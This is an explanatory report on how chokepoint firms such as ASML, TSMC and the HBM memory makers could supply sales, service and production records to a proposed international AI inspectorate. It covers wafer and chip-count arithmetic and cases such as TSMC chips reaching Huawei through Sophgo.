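# Chokepoint states and firms such as the Netherlands, Taiwan and ASML as sources of verification information

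## What would an AI inspectorate need to know, and who in the chip supply chain knows it?

Researchers have drafted international agreements that would limit how far states and companies may develop artificial intelligence (AI). A state that signs such an agreement will want to check whether the others are keeping it, which arms-control specialists call verification. In the nuclear field, the International Atomic Energy Agency does much of this work. Its inspectors visit declared nuclear plants and leave cameras and seals behind. An AI inspectorate would be an international body that checks whether states keep an AI agreement, but so far it exists only in proposals.

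Most of the proposals start from computer hardware. Anyone who holds an AI model's file can copy it, but AI chips, the processors that train and run the models, are physical objects that fill halls and draw megawatts of power. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a short brief by independent scientists, argues for focusing on hardware because frontier AI requires computing power, which inspectors can count, states can withhold and very few companies supply. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

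TSMC sits at a chokepoint, a step in the supply chain that most production must pass through and that few firms or states control. The Dutch company ASML sits at another, because it alone sells the machines that print the finest circuit patterns. Firms like these keep ordinary business records of orders, shipments, servicing, export licences and warranty claims. An inspectorate might learn from these records how much AI hardware exists and where it went, if the firms and their governments were willing to share them.

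As of the end of 2026, no agreement in force obliges the United States or China to declare its AI chips to a foreign inspector. The detailed drafts of such an agreement come from research institutes, and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) conceded in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the political will for their draft did not yet exist.

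### What inspectors would check

That draft is severe, but it is specific enough to be a good worked example. It would create an inspectorate called the Coalition Technical Body, which would answer to an Executive Council whose initial members are the United States and China.

Its central rule limits the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would require approval and monitoring, and below 10²² anyone could train freely. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the upper limit.

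An inspector has to infer FLOP from the number of chips and how long they run. Analysts express computing capacity in H100-equivalents, after Nvidia's H100 chip. Under the assumptions that Scher and colleagues use, one H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that rate, sixteen H100s need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, the prohibited amount. A thousand reach the prohibited amount in twelve days, and 100,000 in under three hours. An inspectorate enforcing a limit on training therefore needs to know who has how many chips.

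Each state would have 120 days to register every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents of capacity, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025. The register would give each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, how they are connected, and their serial numbers where they exist. States would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction.

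A register also needs a way to tell chips apart. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, notes that chips without unique identifiers are more or less interchangeable. An owner could therefore show inspectors the same chip at two sites. A secret key inside the hardware would prevent this if it were secure enough. Where inspectors visit in person, the report suggests that marking each chip with adhesive glitter and photographing it might be enough.

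The registered clusters would sit in monitored data centres, where inspectors could use cameras, power meters and repeat runs of declared computing jobs to confirm that nobody was training a forbidden model. Suppliers could add little here, since a firm that sold a chip three years ago does not ordinarily know what the chip is computing today. Checking what data centres compute is also the least mature part of the field. Harack and colleagues judge that nobody can yet verify rules on it, though a few years of serious effort might change that. They regard methods for estimating total computing power as relatively mature already, and suppliers' records could help with those estimates.

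The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a lighter arrangement. Developers would notify their government or an international body before a large training run, and the companies that rent out computing power would check for that notification before granting access. Cloud companies would therefore be the ones to report violations. This would catch a developer who rents computing power, but not a government using its own undeclared data centre, because no cloud company would be involved.

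### Declared hardware and hidden hardware

All of these rules depend on declarations, meaning a state's or firm's own statements of what it owns, makes or transfers. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors must confirm that declared uses of AI hardware are accurately described and lawful, and that there are no undeclared uses. An undeclared use might be a forbidden job on a registered cluster or any job on an unregistered one.

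An inspectorate would have to check the hardware a state declares and find any it does not. Inspectors can check declared hardware by visiting a known building and counting what is there against a list, but for undeclared hardware they start with neither a list nor an address. Baker and colleagues argue that a verification regime is about as strong as its weakest part, because a cheating state will pick the route with the lowest chance of detection. Even excellent monitoring of declared data centres therefore achieves little if a government can secretly fill an undeclared one.

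Supplier records bear on both tasks. Suppose suppliers delivered 50,000 chips to a country whose government declares 42,000. The inspectorate now has a discrepancy of 8,000, a mismatch between a declaration and another record. It proves nothing yet: the chips may be in a warehouse, in another country after a resale, or in a scrapyard. But it gives inspectors a question to put to a particular government about a particular quantity, which is more than they would get from inspecting the 42,000. (Whether anyone can do the same subtraction for the whole world is a harder matter.)

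Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, which they define as sets of methods that could each do the entire job alone. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure such things as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The layers that rely on people could start with little preparation, but it will probably be possible to circumvent the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress. Network taps and power sensors work only where someone has installed them, and a sales ledger may point to chips in places that have neither. The ledger could not be a seventh layer, because it doesn't show what a chip computed.

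### Why count chips instead of looking for buildings

An inspectorate could search for secret data centres directly, using satellites and electricity data, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives three reasons to concentrate on chips.

The most serious problem is detection. Developers are getting better at distributed training, in which separate data centres work together on one model. A run that needs 100,000 H100s could use 20 sites with 5,000 each. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, roughly the demand of 5,500 American homes, and some 500 data centres worldwide already have capacity above 10 megawatts. Splitting the run might cost more, but a state determined to cheat could bear a 30% increase. Detection also gets harder each year because performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold annually. After three years, the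 same computation needs around a quarter of the power, so each site would draw only 1.5 megawatts.

They also argue that chips are closer than data centres to what the agreement regulates. More than 80% of data-centre electricity serves work other than AI. Inspectors who demanded entry to every large data centre would spend much of their time in buildings with no AI chips, and some of those buildings would house classified government networks. Finally, the supply chain is narrow, because fewer than 20 fabrication plants matter for AI chips.

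In the later draft agreement, Scher and colleagues estimate that intelligence services can probably find sites with about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. The 5,000-chip site is just below the 10,000 level, so the two estimates are compatible, but the case for watching chips depends heavily on distributed training working well at scale. Scher and Thiergart themselves want inspectors to watch both chips and data centres.

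They claim that a state could hide clusters of 5,000 chips "if they have the chips to begin with", and most of the argument depends on that condition. A building of modest size is easy to conceal, but acquiring 100,000 advanced processors without leaving a trace in anyone's records ought to be hard. It is less hard if the processors changed hands before anyone was tracking them, so Scher and Thiergart would inventory existing chips first and then track new ones from the factory. The condition also does not constrain a state that can make its own chips.

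### From lithography machine to data centre

AI chips are made with machines from ASML, a company in the Netherlands. The machines perform lithography, the step in chipmaking that prints circuit patterns on silicon with light. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and ASML is the only seller of EUV machines. Each sale produces an order, an export licence, a shipping record and then years of service logs, so ASML knows which factory has each machine and, through its service connection, something about how the machine is running.

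The factory most likely belongs to TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC is a foundry, a firm that makes chips to other firms' designs, and the design in this case usually comes from Nvidia in California. TSMC prints many copies of the processor on each silicon disc, or wafer. Its production records show how many wafers it processed for each customer and design, and how many of the chips worked. In 2025 most AI chips used versions of TSMC's five-nanometre process. Scher and colleagues thought only two or three plants were likely to support that process, so an inspector checking that year's output would have had few plants to visit.

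Most advanced AI chips carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted right beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominate the HBM market, and each has invoices showing what it sold and to whom. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory in one unit. TSMC also does much of this work in Taiwan, and the packaging plant's records show how many units it finished.

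After packaging and testing, the chip has a serial number, and Nvidia issues an invoice when it sells it. The chip is then built into a server. Dell, HPE and Supermicro in the United States and Lenovo in China sell AI servers, and Taiwanese contract manufacturers assemble many of them. The server maker can match chips to servers and servers to a buyer. That buyer is often a distributor, who resells the server and records a delivery address and the name of the stated user. The data-centre operator then lists the server in an inventory, and may appear in the makers' records again if it files a warranty claim. If the operator resells the server, the makers may never find out.

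### Power over supply and knowledge of destination

Whether a supplier is a chokepoint depends equally on its market share and on how long customers would need to replace it. ASML has the whole EUV market, and no substitute is on sale. TSMC makes around 90% of advanced processors, and a rival would need years and enormous sums to build a comparable plant. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, but a buyer it cut off could turn to other designers. There are many distributors, and a buyer can switch between them in a week. The upstream positions are not permanent. China has many older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that its emerging domestic supply chain already produces some notable AI chips.

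Control of a chokepoint provides both the power to withhold goods and knowledge of where the goods went, though writers on AI governance tend to treat these as one asset. The United States has used the power to withhold for years, through export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Yet Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s have been smuggled into China. The estimate spans a tenfold range because the United States can forbid a sale but cannot track the chips.

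Power over supply and knowledge of where chips end up also sit at opposite ends of the chain. ASML has the greatest power over supply, but its records stop at the chip factory. A distributor may know the data centre's street address but has almost no power over anyone. An inspectorate that recruited only the chokepoint firms would have good figures for how many chips could exist but poor ones for where they are. To locate the chips, it would need the cooperation of many smaller firms, some of which profit from not asking who the final user is.

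The draft agreement relies heavily on the power to withhold sales. Under Article VI, chip sales between member states would normally be allowed but tracked. Sales of chipmaking equipment would need the Executive Council's consensus, and non-members could expect to be refused both chips and equipment. Scher and colleagues treat equipment more strictly because a chip is useful for a few years, while a factory keeps producing chips long after its owner has left the agreement.

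### Who would hand over the records

Article VI would require monitoring of processors and HBM from fabrication through testing, packaging, assembly, sale and installation. Production would halt at any plant where monitoring was not feasible. The article leaves the monitoring methods to an annex that has not been written, so it does not settle whether TSMC would report to the inspectorate directly or through the authorities in Taipei, how much detail the company would give about its customers, or what it could refuse.

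In an appendix, Scher and colleagues go further and suggest gathering several years of sales records from chip companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei and from server makers such as Dell and Lenovo. National authorities would have the complete records, and international inspectors would spot-check samples. They reason that even a classified government project probably bought its chips through a traceable channel at some point. In their ratings, which are judgements rather than measurements, such tracking is very useful for international verification at every cluster size down to 16 chips, whereas satellite images are only somewhat useful at 1,000 chips and no use at 100. Oddly, they rate tracking lower for the smallest clusters when national authorities do the searching, even though those authorities would see more of the records than international inspectors.

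The appendix's list of firms leaves out ASML, TSMC and all specialist memory makers. The authorities who most need a sales record will also often have no jurisdiction over the firm that keeps it, since the paperwork for a server in one country may be in California or Taiwan.

Other proposals go little further. Scher and Thiergart recommend working with countries and companies so that good information about the supply chain "reaches the correct decision-makers", but leave a fuller treatment to others. Harack and colleagues advise states to begin expanding their tracking of AI chips and chipmaking equipment now, even if each state keeps its data to itself at first. They list as an open research problem whether Nvidia and TSMC could show that they follow agreed rules without revealing trade secrets.

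Under Article X of the draft agreement, the inspectorate would take precautions to protect commercial secrets, but it would also have to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. If TSMC gave the inspectorate a list of its customers and their orders, both governments would get it too.

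## What does ASML learn by servicing its machines?

Lithography machines need replacement parts and software updates throughout their working lives, and downtime can cost the owner thousands of euros a minute. ASML employs around 10,000 people in customer support to prevent this. Their work produces service logs that would interest an inspectorate, because lithography machines limit how many advanced chips a factory can make.

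### Engineers, parts and upgrades

ASML keeps engineers inside its customers' factories. ASML's *Our business strategy* profiles Edison Alameda, who supports EUV machines in Chandler, Arizona. His day begins at seven with a report on the customer's problems over the previous twelve hours and the night team's response. When a machine stops, first-line engineers work on it in the factory while Alameda studies its data remotely. If they need more time on the machine, he has to justify the request to the customer. Local staff solve about 95% of problems and take the rest to a regional support network. So somebody at ASML probably knows within half a day whether a given machine at that site is working.

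Governments have no access in China comparable to ASML's. According to the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, American officials need permission from the Chinese authorities to check where a chipmaking tool ended up. A visit can take weeks or months to arrange, and Chinese security personnel escort the visitors. An ASML engineer gets in because the factory wants its machine repaired. Liu reported in *ASML to Add 300 Staff in China This Year* (2026) that the company planned to hire about 300 more people in China that year, including service and installation engineers. But an engineer who has come to replace a faulty part sees little beyond the machine and the room around it, and has no reason to see the factory's order book.

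Spare parts are a second source of information. ASML claims to fill more than 99% of requests for parts within 24 hours by storing them close to customers' machines. It also takes back used parts, and its *Strategic report*, from its annual report for 2025, gives a reuse rate of 90% for them. In principle, an inspectorate could use these orders and returns as a rough check on activity. If a factory declares a machine idle but keeps ordering the parts that wear out with use, the inspectorate would have reason to ask why, though the factory may only be stockpiling before an export ban.

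Software updates and upgrades change what a machine can do. ASML's current standard EUV model prints up to 220 wafers an hour, 37% more than its predecessor, and in 2025 the company upgraded machines it had already delivered so that they reached that speed. To estimate capacity, the inspectorate therefore needs to know the machines' models and upgrades as well as how many there are. ASML has both the models and the upgrades in its records.

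ASML also sells a relocation service that includes planning, special tooling and engineers to reinstall the machine. A customer moving an EUV machine has little choice but to use this service. Tom's Hardware reports in *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped* that one machine weighs 180 tons and has 100,000 components, which travel on several aircraft. ASML would ordinarily learn of the move during planning, well before the machine left the building.

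### The remote connection

ASML does much of its support work over a data link. The most detailed public description is in Reback and Gerhardt's *Equipment and Fab Integration Solutions* (2025), a set of slides from a December 2025 conference. Eduard Gerhardt is an ASML engineer, and Bob Reback works for PDF Solutions, which supplies the connection software, secureWISE. ASML has used secureWISE since 2005, and it supports all of ASML's equipment.

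ASML can use the link to download files from a machine, either on a schedule or when an engineer needs them. A web connection lets ASML monitor performance automatically, which Gerhardt considers necessary around the clock. Engineers can send the machine authorised commands. They can also view its screen remotely, but they can take control of it only when an operator at the factory approves. ASML uses the data to predict failures, prepare software patches and upgrades, and help customers get more good chips from each wafer.

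One of ASML's lithography systems has over 100,000 sensors and moving parts that generate data in real time, and Gerhardt reports that machine data has tripled in ten years. However, the slides do not list which measurements leave the factory. An engineer who can retrieve the temperature of a lens may not be able to retrieve the name of the job that was running. "Supports all equipment" means that any ASML machine could be online if its owner allowed it, not that every machine is.

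### The EUV inventory

ASML made its strongest claims about what it knows in June 2026, while rebutting an American accusation that one of its EUV machines had reached China. Bloomberg reported on an internal ASML presentation, and Tom's Hardware summarised its contents. ASML counted 314 EUV systems operating worldwide and another 26 retired, with none in China. It said that EUV machines communicate with it continuously, so it can detect interruptions and abnormal activity, and that customers cannot dismantle, move and reinstall one without its direct help.

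The Chinese news portal 凤凰网 reported in *ASML CEO富凯* (2026) that ASML answered the American questions with a list of its machines. In the same report, the company's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, claimed to know the location and operating condition of every EUV machine.

All of these claims come from ASML, which badly wanted the accusation to go away. But they support one another in a way that entries in a list of deliveries would not. A government trying to move an EUV machine to a secret factory would have to explain the broken connection, dismantle 180 tons of equipment without the people who know how, and then run the machine without ASML's parts and repairs. A determined state might manage one of these, but doing all of them without anyone at ASML noticing looks very hard.

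When a machine goes silent, however, ASML learns only that something has happened to it, not what happened or where the machine is, and must ask the customer or send an engineer to find out. The 26 retired machines, about 8% of the 340 in the inventory, are harder to track because a machine that has been switched off for good presumably sends no signal. The evidence for where they are must be paperwork and whatever ASML's engineers saw when the machines were retired. An inspectorate would want each retired machine's serial number and a record of what happened to it, including its mirrors and light source.

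An inspectorate would also have to settle what words such as "sold" mean. Tom's Hardware reported that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, bought one EUV machine, which remains in the Netherlands. Yet ASML told Reuters that it had never sold an EUV system to a customer in China, according to a December 2025 article that a forum user reposted on SemiWiki. Both statements may be true if ASML counts a sale only on delivery. An inspectorate that compared a list of orders with a list of shipments would then find a discrepancy of one machine even though nobody had hidden anything.

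### What the data could reveal about production

ASML can easily tell where an EUV machine is, because it installed the machine and has engineers beside it. It can tell when the machine is running almost as easily, because it monitors the machine continuously. *Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen* attributes growth in service sales partly to heavier use of lithography tools, so ASML also has some measure of use across its customers.

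ASML also has some wafer counts. By the end of 2025, its customers had processed more than 400,000 wafers on High NA systems, the newest generation of EUV machine. ASML does not say in its annual report whether it read that figure from the machines or asked customers for it. Either way, since ASML can publish the total, it could probably give an inspectorate the numbers behind it.

The count is hard to convert into chips because a chip has many layers, and its wafer goes back into a lithography machine to have each one printed. The machine therefore counts passes, and one finished wafer accounts for many. Suppose a factory has ten EUV machines that each print 220 wafers an hour and run for 80% of the year. Together they make about 15 million passes in a year. If the design needs 20 EUV layers, the factory has processed around 770,000 wafers, and if it needs ten, around 1.5 million. (Both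 layer counts are illustrations.) The actual number of layers depends on the customer's manufacturing process. ASML may know it roughly from working with the customer, but would need the customer to confirm it.

ASML also can't tell from a count of passes whose chip the factory was printing. The pattern comes from a mask, a kind of stencil that the customer loads into the machine. TSMC uses EUV machines to make chips for both Nvidia and Apple, as TechSpot notes in *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* (2026). A thousand passes for a phone processor add as much to the total as a thousand for an AI chip. Even if ASML could recognise a design, it would not learn who would buy the chip or what they would run on it.

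Customers' designs pass through some of ASML's products, such as the software it sells to help chipmakers work out how to draw their masks. But a chipmaker can run this software on its own computers without sending the results to ASML. Whether any design data reaches ASML would depend on the service contract and on what the customer chose to share when something went wrong.

It is less clear how much ASML learns about yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. ASML makes inspection machines that search wafers for defects, and the newest can give chipmakers information up to a month and a half earlier than the electrical tests at the end of production. Engineers who help a customer with defects will form some idea of how well a production line is doing, but they don't have the final test results, which are needed to know how many chips work.

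A wafer can take up to six months to become finished chips, so a jump in lithography activity would show up in ASML's service data months before the chips were finished. If a factory had declared a production cut, an inspectorate could ask about the jump while the wafers were still in the factory.

### DUV machines in China

ASML says there are no EUV machines in China, so the machines that matter there are DUV. The most capable are immersion machines, which keep a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer detail. Factories can print even finer detail by using several exposures for a single layer. Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) judged in *The Lithography Loophole* that China's "several hundred" DUV machines could almost certainly print millions of high-end processor dies in 2026. Dies are the separate pieces of silicon that Huawei packages into AI chips.

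Nobody outside the industry seems to know how many of these machines are running, and the published counts measure different things. The largest, around 1,400, came from Shen Bo, the head of ASML in China, in 2023. It includes both DUV lithography machines and metrology machines, which only measure printed wafers. An editor's note in Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025 (Updated)* explains that the 600 DUV machines he appeared to project for that year in the same interview were a mistranslation, but the headline still has the number.

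The Centre for Technology & Statecraft counted only immersion machines and estimated that ASML had delivered 343 of them to China between 2012 and early 2026, according to WinFuture's *Großeinkauf* (2026). Of these, 270 were one model, the NXT:1980i. The Chinese business site 虎嗅网, in *美方欲切断在华DUV维保，荷兰：美国不是ASML的老板* (2026), cautions that the total is an estimate of cumulative imports from public data and does not show how many machines still work. WinFuture lists six of the machines as the NXT:2000i, while 虎嗅网 lists them as the NXT:2100i, a later model.

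Most of the 343 machines are probably still working. ASML estimates that about 95% of the systems it has sold in the last 30 years remain in use, which would mean about 326 of these. The share could be higher, because the Centre believes that 179 of the NXT:1980i machines arrived in 2024 and 2025. But nobody can confirm the deliveries for those two years from ASML's published accounts. The 95% is also a worldwide average across ASML's products, and a machine still in use may not be in the factory that first bought it. ASML could presumably replace these estimates with a list of serial numbers, at least for the machines it still services.

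### How customers can limit what ASML sees

The remote connection depends on the customer's cooperation. Gerhardt lists firewalls, encryption and access control among its main requirements, and an operator has to agree before ASML takes over the screen. A factory could probably cut the link altogether. This would be conspicuous with an EUV machine, because ASML expects to receive data from all of them continuously. ASML has made no such claim about DUV machines. If some of them are offline for ordinary reasons, such as a customer's security policy, ASML can infer very little from another being offline.

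Customers can also do more of the maintenance themselves. ASML's training centres in the Netherlands and Taiwan teach customers' staff to find faults and maintain the machines. When a factory handles a repair alone, ASML's engineers have one fewer visit to record.

The use of outside engineers is more damaging. The House Select Committee cites a *Financial Times* report of December 2025 that Chinese factories were upgrading older ASML DUV machines with second-hand components and engineers from other firms. The upgraded machines were good enough to sustain production of 7-nanometre chips for phones and AI, one generation behind the TSMC process used for most AI chips in 2025. The added components allegedly included wafer stages, optics, sensors and control systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines*. ASML's records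 could then list the correct factory and serial number but understate the machine's capability, and an inspectorate that relied on them would underestimate what the factory could make.

Second-hand sales weaken ASML's record of where its machines are. ASML knows who buys the used machines it refurbishes and sells itself. It sold 17 of these in the first half of 2026, alongside 153 new machines (ASML, 2026). But when one chipmaker sells a machine directly to another, ASML may not find out until the new owner asks for parts or help, and an owner with something to hide could go elsewhere for both.

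Sources disagree about how easily Chinese factories could manage without ASML. Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, argued in November 2026 that if its engineers left, other technicians would soon take over and the DUV machines would keep running, but ASML would no longer know how they were running. 凤凰网's *ASML CEO当众泼冷水* (2026) reported the remarks, which he made while the US Congress was considering a ban on such servicing. ASML had a lot of money at stake, since servicing and upgrades brought in nearly 30% of its revenue in the second quarter of 2026. 虎嗅网's article says the factories can do some routine maintenance but still depend heavily on ASML to calibrate core modules, trace difficult faults and repair parts.

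If 虎嗅网 is right, ASML should see the most on the lines that do the most demanding work, including those that make AI chips. The *Financial Times* findings suggest the opposite, because they concern 7-nanometre production, which is about the most demanding work that Chinese factories do. Both may be true, but of different factories or different parts of the same machine. For now, an inspectorate could treat ASML's EUV records as close to a full inventory, but its DUV records for China only as a minimum, because they may miss machines that have changed hands or capability.

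### Other equipment makers

Lithography is one of hundreds of steps in making a chip, and other firms supply the machines for the rest. Applied Materials in the United States is known for machines that deposit thin films on the wafer, and Lam Research for machines that etch them away. Tokyo Electron's products include the equipment that coats wafers with light-sensitive material before lithography. KLA specialises in inspection. These firms also deliver, install and repair complex machines, so they probably have similar records of where the machines are and how much servicing they need. But ASML's practices don't prove what the other firms can see remotely.

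These four firms' sales records can identify customers. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, compared their Chinese sales with ASML's. China spent $38 billion on the five toolmakers' products and services in 2024. Five Chinese companies already under US restrictions were among the toolmakers' top customers between 2022 and 2024. The committee also found that the share of worldwide revenue coming from Chinese state-owned enterprises had more than doubled at each toolmaker.

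An inspectorate could use such records to look for gaps in ASML's records. Suppose a factory has bought enough etching and deposition equipment to process 50,000 wafers a month, but ASML knows of only enough lithography machines there for 10,000. The factory may be waiting for deliveries, or it may have bought ASML machines second-hand. It may also have machines from Nikon, whose equipment many Chinese production lines use alongside ASML's, according to Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?*. Inspectors would have to ask which explanation applies.

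Etching and deposition records might also help with high-bandwidth memory. Its stacked chips need vertical connections through the silicon, which are made with dedicated etching and deposition equipment that ASML does not supply. ASML is only beginning to sell into the later stages of production. It shipped its first lithography machine for advanced packaging in 2025, and Shen told Liu that some packaging firms were becoming customers. But Chinese firms such as Naura and AMEC already sell etching, deposition and cleaning tools, so a factory that buys from them will look smaller in the records of foreign toolmakers such as Applied Materials or Lam than it is.

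## What can foundries, memory makers and packaging plants count?

Foundries, memory makers and packaging plants are best placed to count AI chips as they are made, though they know much less about who ends up with them. A foundry can tell whether it is printing phone processors or AI chips, because each design needs its own set of masks and the foundry bills each wafer to a customer. ASML cannot tell which of these its machines are printing.

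### What a foundry knows about an order

A chip order begins when the customer sends the foundry a file containing the chip's layout. The foundry makes the masks from this file, so it knows how large the chip is, how many layers it has and which manufacturing process it uses. Wafers then move through the factory in numbered lots, and the factory's software logs each step. The foundry knows how many wafers it started for each design, how many it scrapped, how many it shipped and where it sent them. It often ships them to a packaging plant rather than to the customer.

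Before packaging, a machine touches probes to every chip on the wafer and produces a map of the ones that work, which gives the yield. If the customer hires a separate firm to test the wafers, the foundry may not see the final result, though it will have a fair estimate from its own measurements.

IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, includes questions for US officials to ask before they let Nvidia export AI chips to China. Nvidia can answer the ones about its own orders and stock, but only TSMC can say how many wafers a month it starts on a given process, how full those lines are and how much of their capacity it plans to convert. Nobody could get this information by counting machines. TSMC's recent processes share 85–90% of their tools, according to the report, so TSMC can switch much of a line from one generation of chip to another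 without replacing its main equipment.

A foundry may be unable to work out a chip's performance from its layout. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, gives two reasons in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025): a contract may forbid the foundry to analyse the design file, and the analysis may be difficult even when it is allowed. BIS concluded that a foundry can verify the manufacturing process immediately and can verify the number of transistors by checking with the packaging firm. It preferred these two measures to the customer's own account of what the chip can do.

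### From wafers to working chips

Suppose an inspectorate has TSMC's wafer count for one design and nothing else. A standard approximation converts wafers into chips:

chips per wafer ≈ πr²/A − πd/√(2A)

Here r and d are the wafer's radius and diameter, and A is the area of one chip. The first term divides the wafer's area by the chip's. The second subtracts the incomplete chips around the wafer's round edge. Wafers for advanced chips are 300 mm across, and the processor in Nvidia's H100 and H200 measures 814 mm². The terms come to 86.8 and 23.4, so a wafer holds about 63 whole chips.

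Some of the chips on those wafers will be faulty. At a yield of 70%, 10,000 wafers give about 440,000 good chips. If the yield is actually 65% or 75%, the estimate is wrong by about 32,000 chips. That many chips could reach the draft agreement's prohibited 10²⁴ FLOP in about nine hours. IFP cites expectations that TSMC's 3-nanometre lines, which make a newer generation of chips, would be able to start between 140,000 and 200,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. At that rate, they would start 10,000 wafers in about two days.

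TSMC doesn't need the formula, because it arranged the chips on the wafer itself and the wafer maps record which ones passed. But yield would be easy to falsify. A firm could hide good chips by recording them as scrap, and an inspector could not tell the difference by looking at them. Yield is also ambiguous even when nobody is cheating. Designers often sell chips with a few faulty cores switched off, so the same chip may fail for one product and pass for another. An inspectorate would therefore want a figure from someone other than the foundry.

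### Counting memory stacks and finished packages

Memory makers can count stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). An HBM maker prints memory chips on its own wafers and bonds them into stacks, commonly of eight or twelve layers. It should know from its normal operations how many stacks of each type it finished, how many failed and where it delivered the rest. By IFP's figures, SK Hynix and Micron together have close to 80% of the market and Samsung has roughly 20%. The House Select Committee on the CCP reported in 2026 that China's main memory maker, CXMT, had not reached mass production of HBM. Records from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung would therefore cover nearly all the stacks in the world, at least until CXMT reaches mass production.

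An inspectorate could check the memory makers against their suppliers' records. SK Hynix gets almost all of one type of bonding machine from Hanmi, and IFP thinks these machines limit SK Hynix's output at least as much as its supply of memory wafers does. Hanmi's delivery records would give a rough upper limit on the number of stacks SK Hynix could have made.

The packaging plant's records should show how many processors and memory stacks came in, how many finished units went out and how many it threw away. The plant is also the first place in the supply chain that handles the complete product.

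An H200 has six memory stacks. Suppose the memory makers delivered 2.55 million stacks for the batch of 440,000 processors, and the packaging plant still has 30,000 stacks on its shelves. The plant has used 2.52 million, enough for at most 420,000 H200s. If it reports 412,000 finished units and 8,000 failures, the figures agree, and the inspectorate's count of finished chips no longer depends on the yield.

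If the yield was 70%, about 21,000 good processors never received memory and remain unaccounted for. They may be in a storeroom, where inspectors can count them. They may never have existed, if the yield was really 67%. Or somebody may have sent them to a different packaging plant, which an inspectorate would most need to rule out.

Memory counts are especially useful because they come from companies other than TSMC, which makes the processors for almost all the leading US AI chips and also packages the chips. TSMC would therefore supply both the wafer count and the package count, and if it were dishonest, it could make them match. But to hide 30,000 H200s, it would also need the memory makers to fail to account for 180,000 stacks.

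The comparison works best when supplies are tight. All three memory makers had sold out their 2026 production, and Micron's executives expected to meet only half to two-thirds of demand, so memory stacks probably did not sit in warehouses for long. Deliveries would therefore have been close to use. When supplies are plentiful, a plant might hold several months' stock, and inspectors would have to count that too.

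A stack count also doesn't show which chip the memory went into. Nvidia's newer B200 uses the same type of stack as the H200 but needs eight instead of six. The same 600,000 stacks could go into 100,000 H200s or 75,000 B200s, and the B200s would have about 1.7 times as much total processing power. Nvidia can shift stacks between the two without any change by the memory makers. Only the packaging plant's records, or Nvidia's own, would show which chips the stacks went into.

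Outsiders currently have to guess at these numbers. To estimate how many H200s Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, IFP took an outside estimate of 4.3 million H100s and H200s combined and assumed that half were H200s. The two products use the same processor but different memory, so the actual split could be found in TSMC's packaging records but not in its wafer records.

Some researchers want to track individual chips instead of counting totals. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, describe a regime that would track every new AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored facility. They consider this technically sufficient because few plants are involved and governments could halt production in the worst case. They do not analyze legal or commercial obstacles. Tracking chips through to installation would take much more work than counting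 them as they leave the factory, but TSMC's experience with a Chinese customer suggests that an inspectorate would need to do it.

### The chips TSMC made for Sophgo

Huawei designs some of China's most advanced AI processors. The United States bars it from receiving goods made with American technology, including chips from TSMC's factories in Taiwan. TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020.

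In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to study them, opened a Huawei Ascend 910B and found silicon made by TSMC. It matched a chip that TSMC was producing for Sophgo, a Chinese design company, according to a Reuters investigation carried by Claims Journal, *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025). The House Select Committee says Sophgo ordered the chips as its own product and then diverted them to Huawei. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

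TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo after the discovery. In November the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to halt shipments to China of any chips at 7 nanometres or below that could be used for AI, and in January 2025 it put Sophgo on the same restricted list as Huawei. TSMC said publicly that it was committed to complying with the law and was cooperating with the department.

Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the RAND Corporation, estimated that TSMC had made nearly three million chips to this design and that they had probably gone to Huawei. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024), written earlier, within days of the discovery, estimated that Huawei had obtained only "thousands" of wafers, through Sophgo, the associated company Bitmain and many other Chinese design firms. By the formula above, even 10,000 wafers could yield three million chips only if every chip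 worked and each was about a quarter the size of an H100's processor. Large AI processors are rarely that small, so "thousands" was probably too low. TSMC's order records should contain the exact figure.

In April 2025 Reuters' sources said TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more, because the regulations allow a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions. That implies sales of at least $500 million. The House Select Committee still described the penalty as potential in 2026, and BIS does not appear to have announced one since.

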